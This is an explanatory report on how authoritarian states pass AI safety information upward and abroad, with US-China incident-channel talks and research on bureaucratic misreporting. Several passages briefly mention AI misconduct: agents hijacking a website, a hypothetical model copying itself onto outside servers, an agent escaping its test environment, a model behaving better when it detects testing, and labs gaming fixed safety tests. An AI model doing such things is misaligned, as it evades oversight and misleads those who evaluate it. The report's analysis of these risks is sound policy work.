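# How nondemocratic states produce and use AI safety expertise, and what agreements can rely on

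## What would an AI safety agreement need from a nondemocratic state?

An international AI safety agreement commits governments to test or restrict AI systems that could cause serious harm, or to warn one another when something goes wrong with them. The leading AI powers have no binding agreement of this kind. Any such agreement will have to include China, a one-party state, and may also need Russia and the Gulf monarchies. The governments of these countries face no competitive elections, free press or independent courts, so outsiders have fewer ways to find out that an official statement is wrong. Political scientists have also found that rulers in such systems often get poor information from their own officials. An agreement would have to cope with both problems, which are easy to confuse.

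### The US-China talks of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open talks between their governments on AI. Officials had last held such talks in May 2024, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thought it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without them.

The 2024 meeting between the United States and China in Geneva is not an encouraging precedent. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Diplomats can repeat what ministries tell them but can seldom judge whether a test was any good. Later that year, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the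 decision to use nuclear weapons. That was still the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries when the think tank Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, its study of the coming talks. The Geneva channel, the only earlier one, lapsed because of a democratic transfer of power in Washington, a source of unreliability that autocracies have less of.

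For months after the May summit, the two governments announced few details. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the ...", as Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and when it ended both governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

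The American and Chinese announcements did not quite match. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes both. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". The American text uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. These differences are small, but they show how little an outsider can learn about a meeting from either side's official account.

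In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US-China AI dialogue discuss?"), Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what Chinese negotiators wanted next. People involved in the talks told the account that time had been short in September, so the specific questions would wait for November. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

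Describing the American agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm gestures at the meeting, their third of the year, alongside open disputes over AI chips and export controls. The two presidents also joined Vladimir Putin there for what NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) calls the first trilateral summit of the United States, China and Russia.

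It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), published in Caixin on 24 November, still described it as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced since then that a separate session took place, though officials may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the November round. As of early December, the next fixed date is a fourth Trump-Xi meeting, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two governments have agreed on an incident channel, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

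### Which states are nondemocratic

A nondemocratic state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections, even if they can vote. The most widely used classification comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks several thousand country experts to rate political institutions. V-Dem's researchers sort countries into four classes. In a closed autocracy, voters do not choose the chief executive or the legislature in multiparty elections. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not free and fair, or citizens lack the freedoms of speech and association needed to make them meaningful. The other two classes are electoral democracies and liberal democracies. To count as a democracy, a country needs elections that the experts judge free and multiparty in practice, and a score above 0.5 on a 0-to-1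 index that combines clean elections, suffrage, elected officials, freedom of association and freedom of expression.

V-Dem classifies China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as closed autocracies, and Russia as an electoral one. For an AI agreement, who holds power inside the regime matters at least as much as this classification. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz classify autocracies by whether a party, a royal family, the military or a single person controls policy and appointments. China is the standard example of one-party rule, with a party organisation that decides officials' careers from the village up. Russia under Putin is a personalist regime, in which institutions can do little to constrain the leader. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are monarchies, where the ruling family holds the main offices and often the main companies too.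 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42, the leading Emirati AI firm, and is also the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. A safety regulator in Abu Dhabi who found fault with G42 would therefore be only a few steps below the company's own chairman or his family in the chain of command.

Regimes shift between these types. Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and many China scholars now see China as a party system with strong personalist features.

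Among nondemocratic states, China matters most to frontier AI by a wide margin, because its companies build models that compete with American ones. The Gulf states contribute money, energy and data centres, and develop some models of their own. Russian companies train large models that are well behind the leading ones, but Russia has nuclear weapons, skilled hackers and an army at war, so its promises about how it uses AI would matter even if it never trained a leading model.

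Some classifications are disputed, including Singapore's. The People's Action Party has governed the country since 1959. V-Dem's researchers class it as an electoral autocracy, the American organisation Freedom House rates it "partly free", and the Economist Intelligence Unit has called it a "flawed democracy". The three organisations are divided over India in much the same way. Singapore runs a respected AI safety institute and has brought Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on research priorities. Trust in its test results should depend, rather than on how the country is classified, on whether a journalist, a judge or an opposition politician could expose a false result and keep their job.

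### What a government would have to supply

The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so negotiators may have to start by agreeing on a definition. Before the September talks between the US and China, Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the two sides to try to agree on "basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model", according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

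Lawmakers have usually decided which AI models to cover by the amount of computing used in training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10^25. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024. Training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of multiplying six operations by the number of parameters active at each step (37 billion) and by the number of text fragments in the training data (14.8 trillion). A treaty that copied either threshold would not have required a report on V3, even though a reasoning model built on it rivalled OpenAI's best public system a month later.

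DeepSeek published V3 as an open-weight model, which means anyone with enough computing power can download, run and test its trained parameters. Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight. Foreign scientists can check a good deal about these models without asking Beijing for anything, but they can't learn from the parameters what the developer saw during training or what it has kept unreleased. For closed models, and for everything that happens before publication, other countries depend on what the developer and its government tell them. An agreement might call for three kinds of information.

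One thing an agreement would need is safety evaluations, which test whether a model can or tends to do something dangerous and whether its safeguards hold. Mythos, a model the US company Anthropic released in April 2026, gave the US and Chinese governments an obvious subject for these tests, because it showed what Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, describes as unprecedented cyberattack capabilities. American officials now worry about a future Chinese model that is equally capable. If a Chinese laboratory trained one, the United States would want to know what it could do to a power grid or a bank, and whether skilled people could get around its refusals.

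An agreement would also need incident reports, in which a company or government states that an AI system caused serious harm, nearly did so, or escaped its intended limits. In the spring of 2026, for example, a swarm of agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from the American company OpenAI hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. If the agents had been Chinese and the website American, this is roughly the sort of event the new channel would be for.

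Technical commitments are promises about how AI is built, tested or used that someone could in principle check. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced one such promise after Shenzhen, that humans will always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Abiri would like another, and argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel only works once something has gone wrong.

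### A government that lies and a government that does not know

Suppose the channel is running, and American analysts suspect that a Chinese company's model has copied itself onto servers outside the company's control. American officials ask about it through the channel, and the Chinese side falsely replies that there has been no incident.

Washington could receive that same reply in two different situations. The ministry in Beijing may have the full facts and deny them because it fears embarrassment or tighter export controls. Or it may be answering in good faith, because an engineer noticed strange network traffic but a manager who had promised a launch date logged it as a hardware fault, and city officials who had invested in the company saw no reason to ask further.

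When a government lies about its AI systems, other countries need evidence that it does not control and a penalty they can impose if they catch it. A different remedy is needed for a government that does not know about faults in its own systems. It needs engineers who can report faults without being punished, outside testers whose results go directly to its leaders, and regular contact between technical staff on both sides. It might welcome this help, since an escaped model is a danger to the country that built it.

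The wrong remedy for a false report can make things worse. If every false report brings sanctions, an official who learns that their ministry passed one on in good faith has a strong new reason to hide the truth. Sharing intelligence helps a government that didn't know its report was false, but it shows a lying government what foreign agencies can see, and therefore what to hide better next time. Governments could also mistake ignorance for malice. *China US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety work, reports a related warning from a Chinese expert that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

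The two conditions often occur together. Mid-level officials may deceive their superiors and foreigners with the same document, and a leader may prefer not to be told things that would require action. Outsiders will often be unable to tell which condition holds, but negotiators still have to decide which one each clause should guard against.

Both failings also occur in democracies. The public learned about the German website from a news agency. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The company told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, and the *New York Times* reported the breach more than a year later. A free press also doesn't guarantee that leaders know what their subordinates know. In 1986, engineers at the contractor that built the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters argued against launching it in the cold, but the senior NASA managers who gave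 the final approval never heard of the dispute.

Rivalry would give Chinese officials reasons to stay silent under any form of government. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, told an audience in July that talks help Americans understand China's AI vulnerabilities, and that she spoke of "how to exploit" them. Even a democratic China would hesitate to send incident reports to people who think that way. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant in the long-running unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, says the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

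A nondemocratic state can be fairly compared only with a democratic one that has the same military secrets, the same rival, and companies equally keen to protect their share price. If an American firm and a Chinese firm each conceal an accident for six months because a product launch is coming, regime type doesn't explain the delay. Regime type begins to matter if a reporter or a court then exposes the accident in one country and nobody can do so in the other.

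## Why does information get distorted on its way to the top?

Rulers learn about their countries mostly from people who depend on them for their jobs, and sometimes their lives. Economists and political scientists have spent decades studying how this dependence affects what rulers are told. Some of their theories are about citizens who hide their opinions, and others are about officials who withhold information. The theories about officials matter more for AI, because few people outside a laboratory will ever see a dangerous model misbehave.

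### Fear and false praise

The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn about what they really think and do. The economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) gave this old problem its modern name in *The Dictator's Dilemma*. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities that held music contests began sending Nero every prize for the instrument. He concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music, and he had no way of finding out whether he played well.

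People who hide their views from the ruler also hide them from each other. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this preference falsification and used it to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. Suppose ten officials all think a policy is failing. One will say so whatever happens. Two more will speak up once two others have, the fourth will wait for three, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first one speaks, and the ruler dismisses that official as a crank. Now suppose one of the officials waiting for two others decides, for some minor reason, that one is enough. That official speaks, the next one follows, and soon all ten are complaining, though their beliefs have hardly changed.

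In late 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu discovered how little he knew. He stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest to address a crowd that party officials had assembled, the crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) open *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* with this scene and ask whether fear makes rulers less safe. In their model, a popular ruler always gets applause, and an unpopular one gets it with probability q, which rises with repression. If p is the chance that the ruler is popular before the applause, the chance afterward is p / (p + (1 − p)q).

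If a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, applause raises that to 77% in a mild regime, where q is 0.2, but only to 43% in a harsh one, where q is 0.9. In the harsh regime, then, applause is almost no evidence of popularity. The opposition can make the same calculation. In a mild enough regime, it believes the applause and leaves the ruler alone. In a very harsh regime, the ruler ignores the applause and sends out the security forces regardless, which costs little because they are already on the payroll. Ceauşescu's mistake fits a regime between these two, where the ruler gambles that the applause is real while the opposition gambles that it is fake.

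A harsh ruler can therefore tolerate a good deal of ignorance about public opinion, because force works whether or not the threat is real. But force can't repair a faulty AI model, and the nearest equivalent would be to halt work at every laboratory on the suspicion that one of them has a problem. That would set back a country in a technological race.

### What officials hide from their superiors

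Subordinates usually know more about their own work than their superiors do, and often want something different. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and large states have it at every level. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, point out that nearly every official is both a superior and a subordinate. A Chinese prefecture's party secretary wants to know what the county secretaries below are doing, since their scandals could end the prefecture secretary's career, but wants the province to know as little as possible about the prefecture.

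Ambition strengthens both motives. An official who only wants to keep a job needs to hide only major scandals, but one who wants a promotion has reason to hide minor ones too. Appointing a monitor doesn't necessarily help, because the official under scrutiny may be related to the monitor or control the monitor's career. Some superiors choose not to look very hard, which lets them claim innocence and blame the level below if a scandal breaks.

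Pan and Chen tested these ideas on leaked emails from a local propaganda office and found that officials mostly left wrongdoing out of their reports instead of inventing anything. Omission is hard to punish because every line of the report may be true.

Numerical targets give officials another reason to distort information. As the political scientist Jeremy Wallace explained in Good Authority's *Here’s why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable*, Beijing judges local leaders by statistics, and those leaders supervise the bureaucrats who produce them. Inflating the figures is quicker than improving the economy. Targets also draw attention away from what they don't measure. If a ministry judged AI laboratories by their pass rate on a fixed list of dangerous questions, a laboratory could train its model on the list, report an excellent score and never look for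 other dangers.

Rulers also choose who reports to them, and they don't always want the most able person. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2011 that a competent adviser is dangerous because someone who can judge the ruler's position accurately also knows when a plot would succeed. Insecure rulers therefore choose loyal but mediocre advisers. Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* argues that this problem can reinforce itself. Repression reduces the immediate threat but gives rulers more to lose if they fall from power, so they care even more about loyalty, appoint less able people and make worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin think this can happen even in highly institutionalised regimes, so China's elaborate party organisation does not guarantee protection against it. A loyal minister who can't understand a safety evaluation may pass on a flawed one without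 intending to mislead anyone.

### When silence pays

Much of this comes down to a sum that an official can do in their head. Say a city official learns that a local company's model has a dangerous fault. Reporting it has a cost, C, which might be a delayed launch or a furious superior. Hiding it costs nothing unless someone finds out, which happens with probability q and brings a penalty, F. The official reports only if

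q × F > C.

Suppose an official loses 1 by reporting information and 5 if caught hiding it. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected loss from hiding is 0.5, so the official keeps quiet. At 30% it is 1.5, so the official reports. The official's choice changes at 20%, where the expected loss from hiding equals the loss from reporting.

Raising the penalty for cover-ups encourages reporting only if what an official loses by reporting doesn't rise in proportion. Doubling the penalty to 10 lowers the chance of exposure at which the official speaks up from 20% to 10%. But a ruler who is harsh about cover-ups may be just as harsh about the accidents themselves, and if the official's loss from reporting also doubles, the threshold returns to 20%. Journalists, courts and opposition politicians instead raise the chance of exposure. The same inequality applies to a manager at an American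 AI company a month before its stock market listing.

Bad news usually has to pass through several officials who each make this calculation. China has four main levels of government below the centre: province, prefecture, county and township. If officials at each level independently pass a piece of bad news upward with probability 0.8, the chance that Beijing hears it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, even though none of them is especially dishonest.

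The four officials' decisions may not be independent. If they have the same interests, perhaps because they have all backed the same company, they will tend to block the same reports. As much as 80% of bad news could then get through, but the blocked 20% would be the news all four most wanted to hide.

A leader at the top of the original chain shouldn't take much comfort from silence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hazard exists, and officials never raise false alarms. News of a real hazard would reach the leader only 41% of the time, so hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 6%. A sincere report of "no incidents" from this leader gives a foreign government no more evidence than the leader has.

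### How rulers get around their own officials

Rulers know their officials lie to them, and for centuries they have looked for ways around it. Qing emperors had selected officials write to them in secret, bypassing the regular bureaucracy. China scholars describe the Communist Party's present methods as attempts to bypass "lying mouths". Beijing sends inspection teams into provinces and ministries to collect tips and question officials. Journalists at the state news agency Xinhua write internal reference bulletins with news too sensitive for the public, and citizens can use petition offices to complain to authorities above their local officials. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) notes that authoritarian governments also run opinion polls that only officials can see, because they want to know what the public thinks without letting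 the public know it too.

Complaints are valuable because citizens have little reason to collude with the official who wronged them. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov, who studied complaints in communist Bulgaria and China, adds that people complain only while they expect someone to respond. A sudden drop in complaints can therefore be a worse sign than a large number of them.

Partly free media can also act as a check on bureaucrats. Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Sonin argued in 2009 that dictators without much oil allow freer media because they need competent bureaucrats and can't get them without some outside check. By that logic, Russia and the Gulf monarchies have less reason than China to tolerate critical reporters, though an oil state that wants a serious AI industry will need competent bureaucrats too.

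Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) shows how a regime can allow investigative reporting on low-ranking officials while limiting the risk of revolt. In an early version of the model, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009), the government lets journalists expose local failures up to some limit and punishes the officials concerned. Suppose the limit is 10% of communities. If 6% have something to complain about, journalists report every case. If 30% do, censors step in after a third of the cases have appeared. Citizens can't tell whether the true figure is 10% or 30%, so they don't learn how many others might join a revolt. The government can't tell either, because it has censored the reports it relies on.

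Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, describes one such investigation, in which the newspaper *Southern Weekly* used phone records and expense logs to show that township leaders had run gambling sessions inside the police station. But Lorentzen's model depends on keeping the criticism local, and a serious fault in one of the country's best-known AI models would embarrass people in Beijing.

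Some leaders look for numbers that are harder to fake. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who then ran Liaoning province and later became premier, told the American ambassador that the province's GDP figures were "man-made", according to a diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks. He preferred electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans. Railways charge for freight by weight and banks charge interest, so somebody with money at stake was already checking two of those figures. Personal connections also help leaders get accurate information. *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems* (Jiang and Wallace, 2017) found that formal and informal channels substitute for each other in Chinese economic reporting.

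In the four-layer chain, adding a separate channel that catches 30% of hazards raises the share that reaches the leader from 41% to 59%. The gain is much smaller if the channel isn't independent, as when an inspector relies on the mayor for documents or hopes to work for the mayor's patron.

Channels like these probably work well when many people can see a problem and the people responsible are unimportant, but badly when the leader's own policy is the problem or only a few insiders know about it. Villagers can petition about a poisoned river, for example, but they won't notice that an AI model behaves better when it detects a test.

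### Can AI give rulers a clearer view?

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning can worsen the distortion of information in autocracies. Officials already doctor politically important data, so a system that learns from the data will learn the doctoring too. If leaders then act on its output, their decisions shape the next round of data, and the error can grow. Democracies also build biased systems, but the people they affect can protest or sue. In an autocracy, the bias may stay invisible to the people at the top. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has suggested nearly the opposite, that machine learning could turn a dictatorship's habit of concentrating information in one place from a handicap into an advantage.

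Farrell later conceded that the article's boldest statements were "plausibility claims". He also thought the political scientist Eddie Yang had since found good evidence for a similar argument. Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a Chinese company's model for spotting politically sensitive content. He reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that censorship AI becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially in political crises. People who have censored themselves for years leave few examples of what they might say when they stop. More of the same data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users faced no such censorship, helped a lot.

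Officials can also corrupt a system directly. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write that in 2022 local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anyone in Beijing relying on those codes would have seen a health risk instead of a banking scandal. Anastasopoulos and Lian also suspect vendors of overstating how reliable their surveillance products are, and worry that bad data looks more authoritative when it comes from a computer.

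There is evidence on the other side, but it concerns control, and a government can get better at breaking up protests without learning why people are protesting. *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial recognition in China, found that local unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Platforms such as WeChat and Weibo adopted AI censorship because it can handle a volume of posts that human reviewers can't, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

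A better argument for AI as a source of knowledge is that it could remove some of the people who pass information upward. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes a warning that autocrats with AI would no longer need humans to carry out their orders. They might also no longer need humans to write their reports. If a ministry's AI system could read a laboratory's server logs directly, four layers might shrink to one, and the 41% would become 80%. Fear of superiors wouldn't distort the logs as it can distort an official's report. But the laboratory would still decide what to log, and someone in the ministry would decide which alerts the minister sees.

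In practice, governments may use language models for more routine tasks. CAICT (2023), a Chinese government think tank, recommended large models for collecting and summarising information. Some Chinese civil servants already draft documents with AI, and one in Beijing told the South China Morning Post that the results were outdated and one-size-fits-all (*China’s bureaucrats turn to AI, handwriting robots to cope with official paperwork*). An unusual warning could easily get lost in such drafts. The models also absorb official views from their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that government control of the media already affects what such models write, so a leader who asks one about the national mood may partly get back the government's own propaganda.

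So Farrell and colleagues were probably right that AI won't solve the dictator's dilemma. These studies don't show whether it makes rulers more deluded, because none of them compares what leaders believe with and without it. Yang's results also concern a censorship system that learned from social media posts, and they may not apply to today's models, which can do much more with code, logs and foreign-language sources.

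### Which facts about AI should reach the top

Good news should reach leaders easily, and people will probably exaggerate it along the way. A laboratory that beats an American model on a famous benchmark will make sure Beijing knows. Complaints about shortages of chips or electricity should also get through, because the people complaining hope to receive more.

Some bad news should still reach the top. Reports of foreign accidents have a clear path, because nobody in China loses a job when an American company's agents hijack a German website. If a domestic AI failure shuts down a city's payment system, millions of people will notice, so hiding it would be pointless. The same is true of many faults in open-weight models, which foreign researchers can find on their own. With a 90% chance of exposure, the expected loss from hiding in the example above is 4.5, compared with 1 from reporting.

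According to the theory, near misses are the problems least likely to be reported. If an AI agent gets out of its test environment at night and three engineers shut it down before it does any damage, the chance of exposure might be 5%, which makes the expected loss from silence 0.25. Unless someone has made the loss from reporting very small, the engineers' manager will say nothing. The theory also predicts poor reporting of disappointing safety tests just before a launch, and of faults in a company that belongs to the ruler's family or in a project that the ruler has personally praised.

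Security agencies, by contrast, have an incentive to exaggerate foreign dangers, because a frightening report about a rival's AI can bring them money and influence. A leader could end up too worried about other countries' models and not worried enough about domestic ones. An American president could easily get the same lopsided briefing, but would be more likely to learn about a domestic near miss from the press.

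## How large are the distortions that have been measured?

To measure how much an official has distorted a report, researchers need a second record of the same facts, one the official could not alter. Such records are rare, but researchers have found several, including leaked emails, readings from automatic air sensors, satellite images of city lights and registers of deaths. Much of the best evidence comes from China, where thousands of local governments send similar information up the same hierarchy.

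### What one prefecture left out

Pan and Chen analysed emails from the propaganda department of a prefecture in south central China, which they call J. Prefecture. The department's staff read online complaints and summarised them in monitoring reports. The email archive holds 643 of these reports, describing 3,423 complaints from 2012 to 2014. Some reports went to the province and others stayed inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare what local officials knew with what those officials told the province.

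The main analysis covers January to November 2014, when the archive is fullest. The department recorded 1,412 complaints in those months, not counting exact duplicates, and sent 590 of them (42%) to the province. How likely it was to send a complaint on depended on whom the complaint accused.

| Whom the complaint accused of wrongdoing | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
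| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| No government | about 1,011 | about 434 | 43% |

(The article's text gives 31% for the first group, but its counts work out to 22%.) A county has ties in this sense if at least two of the prefecture's 14 top leaders came from it or had worked there.

J. Prefecture therefore hid bad news selectively. It was at least as willing to report crimes in counties where its leaders had no connections as to report a smelly rubbish depot. After Pan and Chen accounted for other explanations, such as how many people a complaint affected and whether the writer had first-hand experience, complaints about the prefecture were still 21 percentage points less likely to reach the province. Among complaints about counties, those that accused well-connected ones were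 11 points less likely to reach it than the rest, though this result passes only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance. The most cheerful complaints were 51 points more likely to reach the province than the angriest.

The department had little opportunity to delete complaints, because 84% of them were on websites it didn't control. It mostly left them online but omitted them from its reports, which gave inspectors no false statement to disprove. The department also described the public mood generously. Only 20 of its reports called the mood negative, and all 20 softened the word.

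The evidence comes from one prefecture, and outsiders don't know who leaked the emails or whether the archive is complete. Provincial leaders may have heard about the missing complaints by telephone, though Pan and Chen reply that officials who expected this would have had less reason to hide anything. The complaints were also unproven, since checking them wasn't the department's job. However, J. Prefecture does not look unusual. In 45 of 54 randomly sampled prefectures, as in J. Prefecture, leaders still hoped for a promotion that their provincial superiors had already had. By December 2016, Xi's anti-corruption campaign had not implicated any of J. Prefecture's prefecture-level officials, including those whom citizens had accused.

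### Pollution readings and accident deaths

Chinese cities used to help measure the air pollution on which the central government judged them. The government suspected tampering and automated the monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses this change to estimate how much pollution the cities had been hiding.

Their method, regression discontinuity, compares readings just before and just after the day a city automated its monitoring. Factories and traffic don't change much overnight, and researchers can adjust for the weather, so a lasting jump on exactly that day probably comes from the change in measurement. Greenstone and colleagues made this comparison at each of 654 monitoring stations and found that reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% and stayed up. If the new readings were right, the old ones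 had shown only about three-quarters of the pollution.

The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) found an average rise of 28.2 micrograms at stations in 123 cities. The rise alone is nearly twice the yearly average that the World Health Organization now recommends as a limit for all PM10. Readings went up in more than 70% of the cities, but only 33 cities had a rise that was statistically significant on its own. The study is therefore much better evidence that underreporting was widespread than that any particular city did it. A 2020 version by Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer cities and those with dirtier air had underreported more.

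A replication by Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024) reproduced the results and found that they held up with different weather data and statistical choices. It also looked for a jump in satellite measurements of haze, which would suggest that the air itself had got worse, and found none in the full sample and a negligible one in part of it. Satellite data can't rule out that the new instruments simply read higher than the old ones, but that effect would probably have been more uniform across cities.

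The false readings misled the public as well as Beijing. Garnache and colleagues estimate that online searches rose 200% for face masks and 28% for air filters after automation.

Deaths should be harder to misreport than dust levels. In 2004 China began giving each province "death ceilings" for workplace and other accidents, and officials who exceeded them could lose their chance of promotion. Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling and found a suspicious cluster of ratios at or just below one. In the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman gives the example of a province with a ceiling of 1,300 that makes sure to report 1,300 deaths rather than 1,301. The cluster had not appeared by the third quarter, so provinces were apparently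 adjusting their totals at the end of the year.

Fisman suspects that officials reclassified deaths, as Chicago's police reportedly did when they came under pressure to reduce homicides. He does not think that officials hid bodies. The cluster doesn't show how many deaths officials reclassified. Some may also have stayed under the ceiling by closing dangerous mines in December, which would have saved lives.

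The decline itself was probably real, at least in coal mining. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, concedes that the official data are not always reliable but finds it almost impossible that safety did not improve remarkably. He credits much of the improvement to government policy. The same targets could have both made mines safer and encouraged false reporting.

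### Economic growth and night lights

A national government can exaggerate too, and no superior will check its figures. Satellites offer a partial substitute, because places generally get brighter at night as they get richer. Martinez (2021), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, asked whether the same increase in light came with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. In simplified form, his model is

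reported growth = (b + c × A) × growth in light,

where A measures how authoritarian a country is. If all governments exaggerate equally, c is zero. Martinez found that it was positive in data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute, which published a summary, gives the example of true growth of 2% that a government reports as 2.7%. Over 20 years, an exaggeration of that size would make the economy look about 15% bigger than it was.

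An earlier version of the paper (Martinez 2017) found that economic structure, electrification, urbanisation and statistical capacity could not explain the gap between autocracies and democracies. The gap was wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. It appeared only in the parts of GDP that rely on government information and that outsiders can't easily verify. This last finding is the most useful for an AI agreement, because it suggests that how honestly a government reports a figure can depend on who can check it.

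The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, object that the relationship between light and growth varies by country, partly because of latitude and how people use electricity. After allowing for this, their estimates of manipulation were more conservative than Martinez's. Gibson also points out that the older satellites blurred their images and couldn't register differences among the brightest places. A newer instrument predicted the GDP of almost 300 European regions 80% better than the older ones did. Such errors would create a false difference between regimes only if they affected autocracies and democracies differently, but they do make a figure like 35% look too precise.

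The estimate is also relative to democracies, so if they exaggerate by a few percent themselves, autocracies exaggerate by more than Martinez's figure. Studies within one country can have the same weakness. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source*, a 2025 paper on China, uses national GDP and night lights to predict what each prefecture should have reported. The paper notes that if the national figure is inflated, this method will make local officials look more honest than they are.

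### Deaths from COVID-19

Every government had to publish the same politically sensitive figures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Early on, Mudit Kapoor and colleagues (2020) checked those figures for signs of manipulation. They found that authoritarian governments' daily figures fluctuated less around their weekly average than other governments' did, and that the first digits of authoritarian governments' death counts didn't follow Benford's law, a pattern that auditors use to detect fraud. Neither test is conclusive, because lockdowns can break the digit pattern without fraud, and figures fluctuate more in a country whose record offices close at weekends.

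Excess deaths are a better measure because they don't depend on the cause of death that doctors record. If 10,000 people die in a month when 7,000 normally would, the excess is 3,000. A government that reports 1,000 COVID-19 deaths for that month has an undercount ratio of three. Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak (2021) collected death registrations for 103 countries and territories and found ratios close to one in much of western Europe, but about 4.5 in Russia, 14 in Belarus and 30 in Uzbekistan. Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper (2022) compared official and excess deaths across regimes and found more underreporting in autocracies, which had appeared to handle the pandemic better than democracies.

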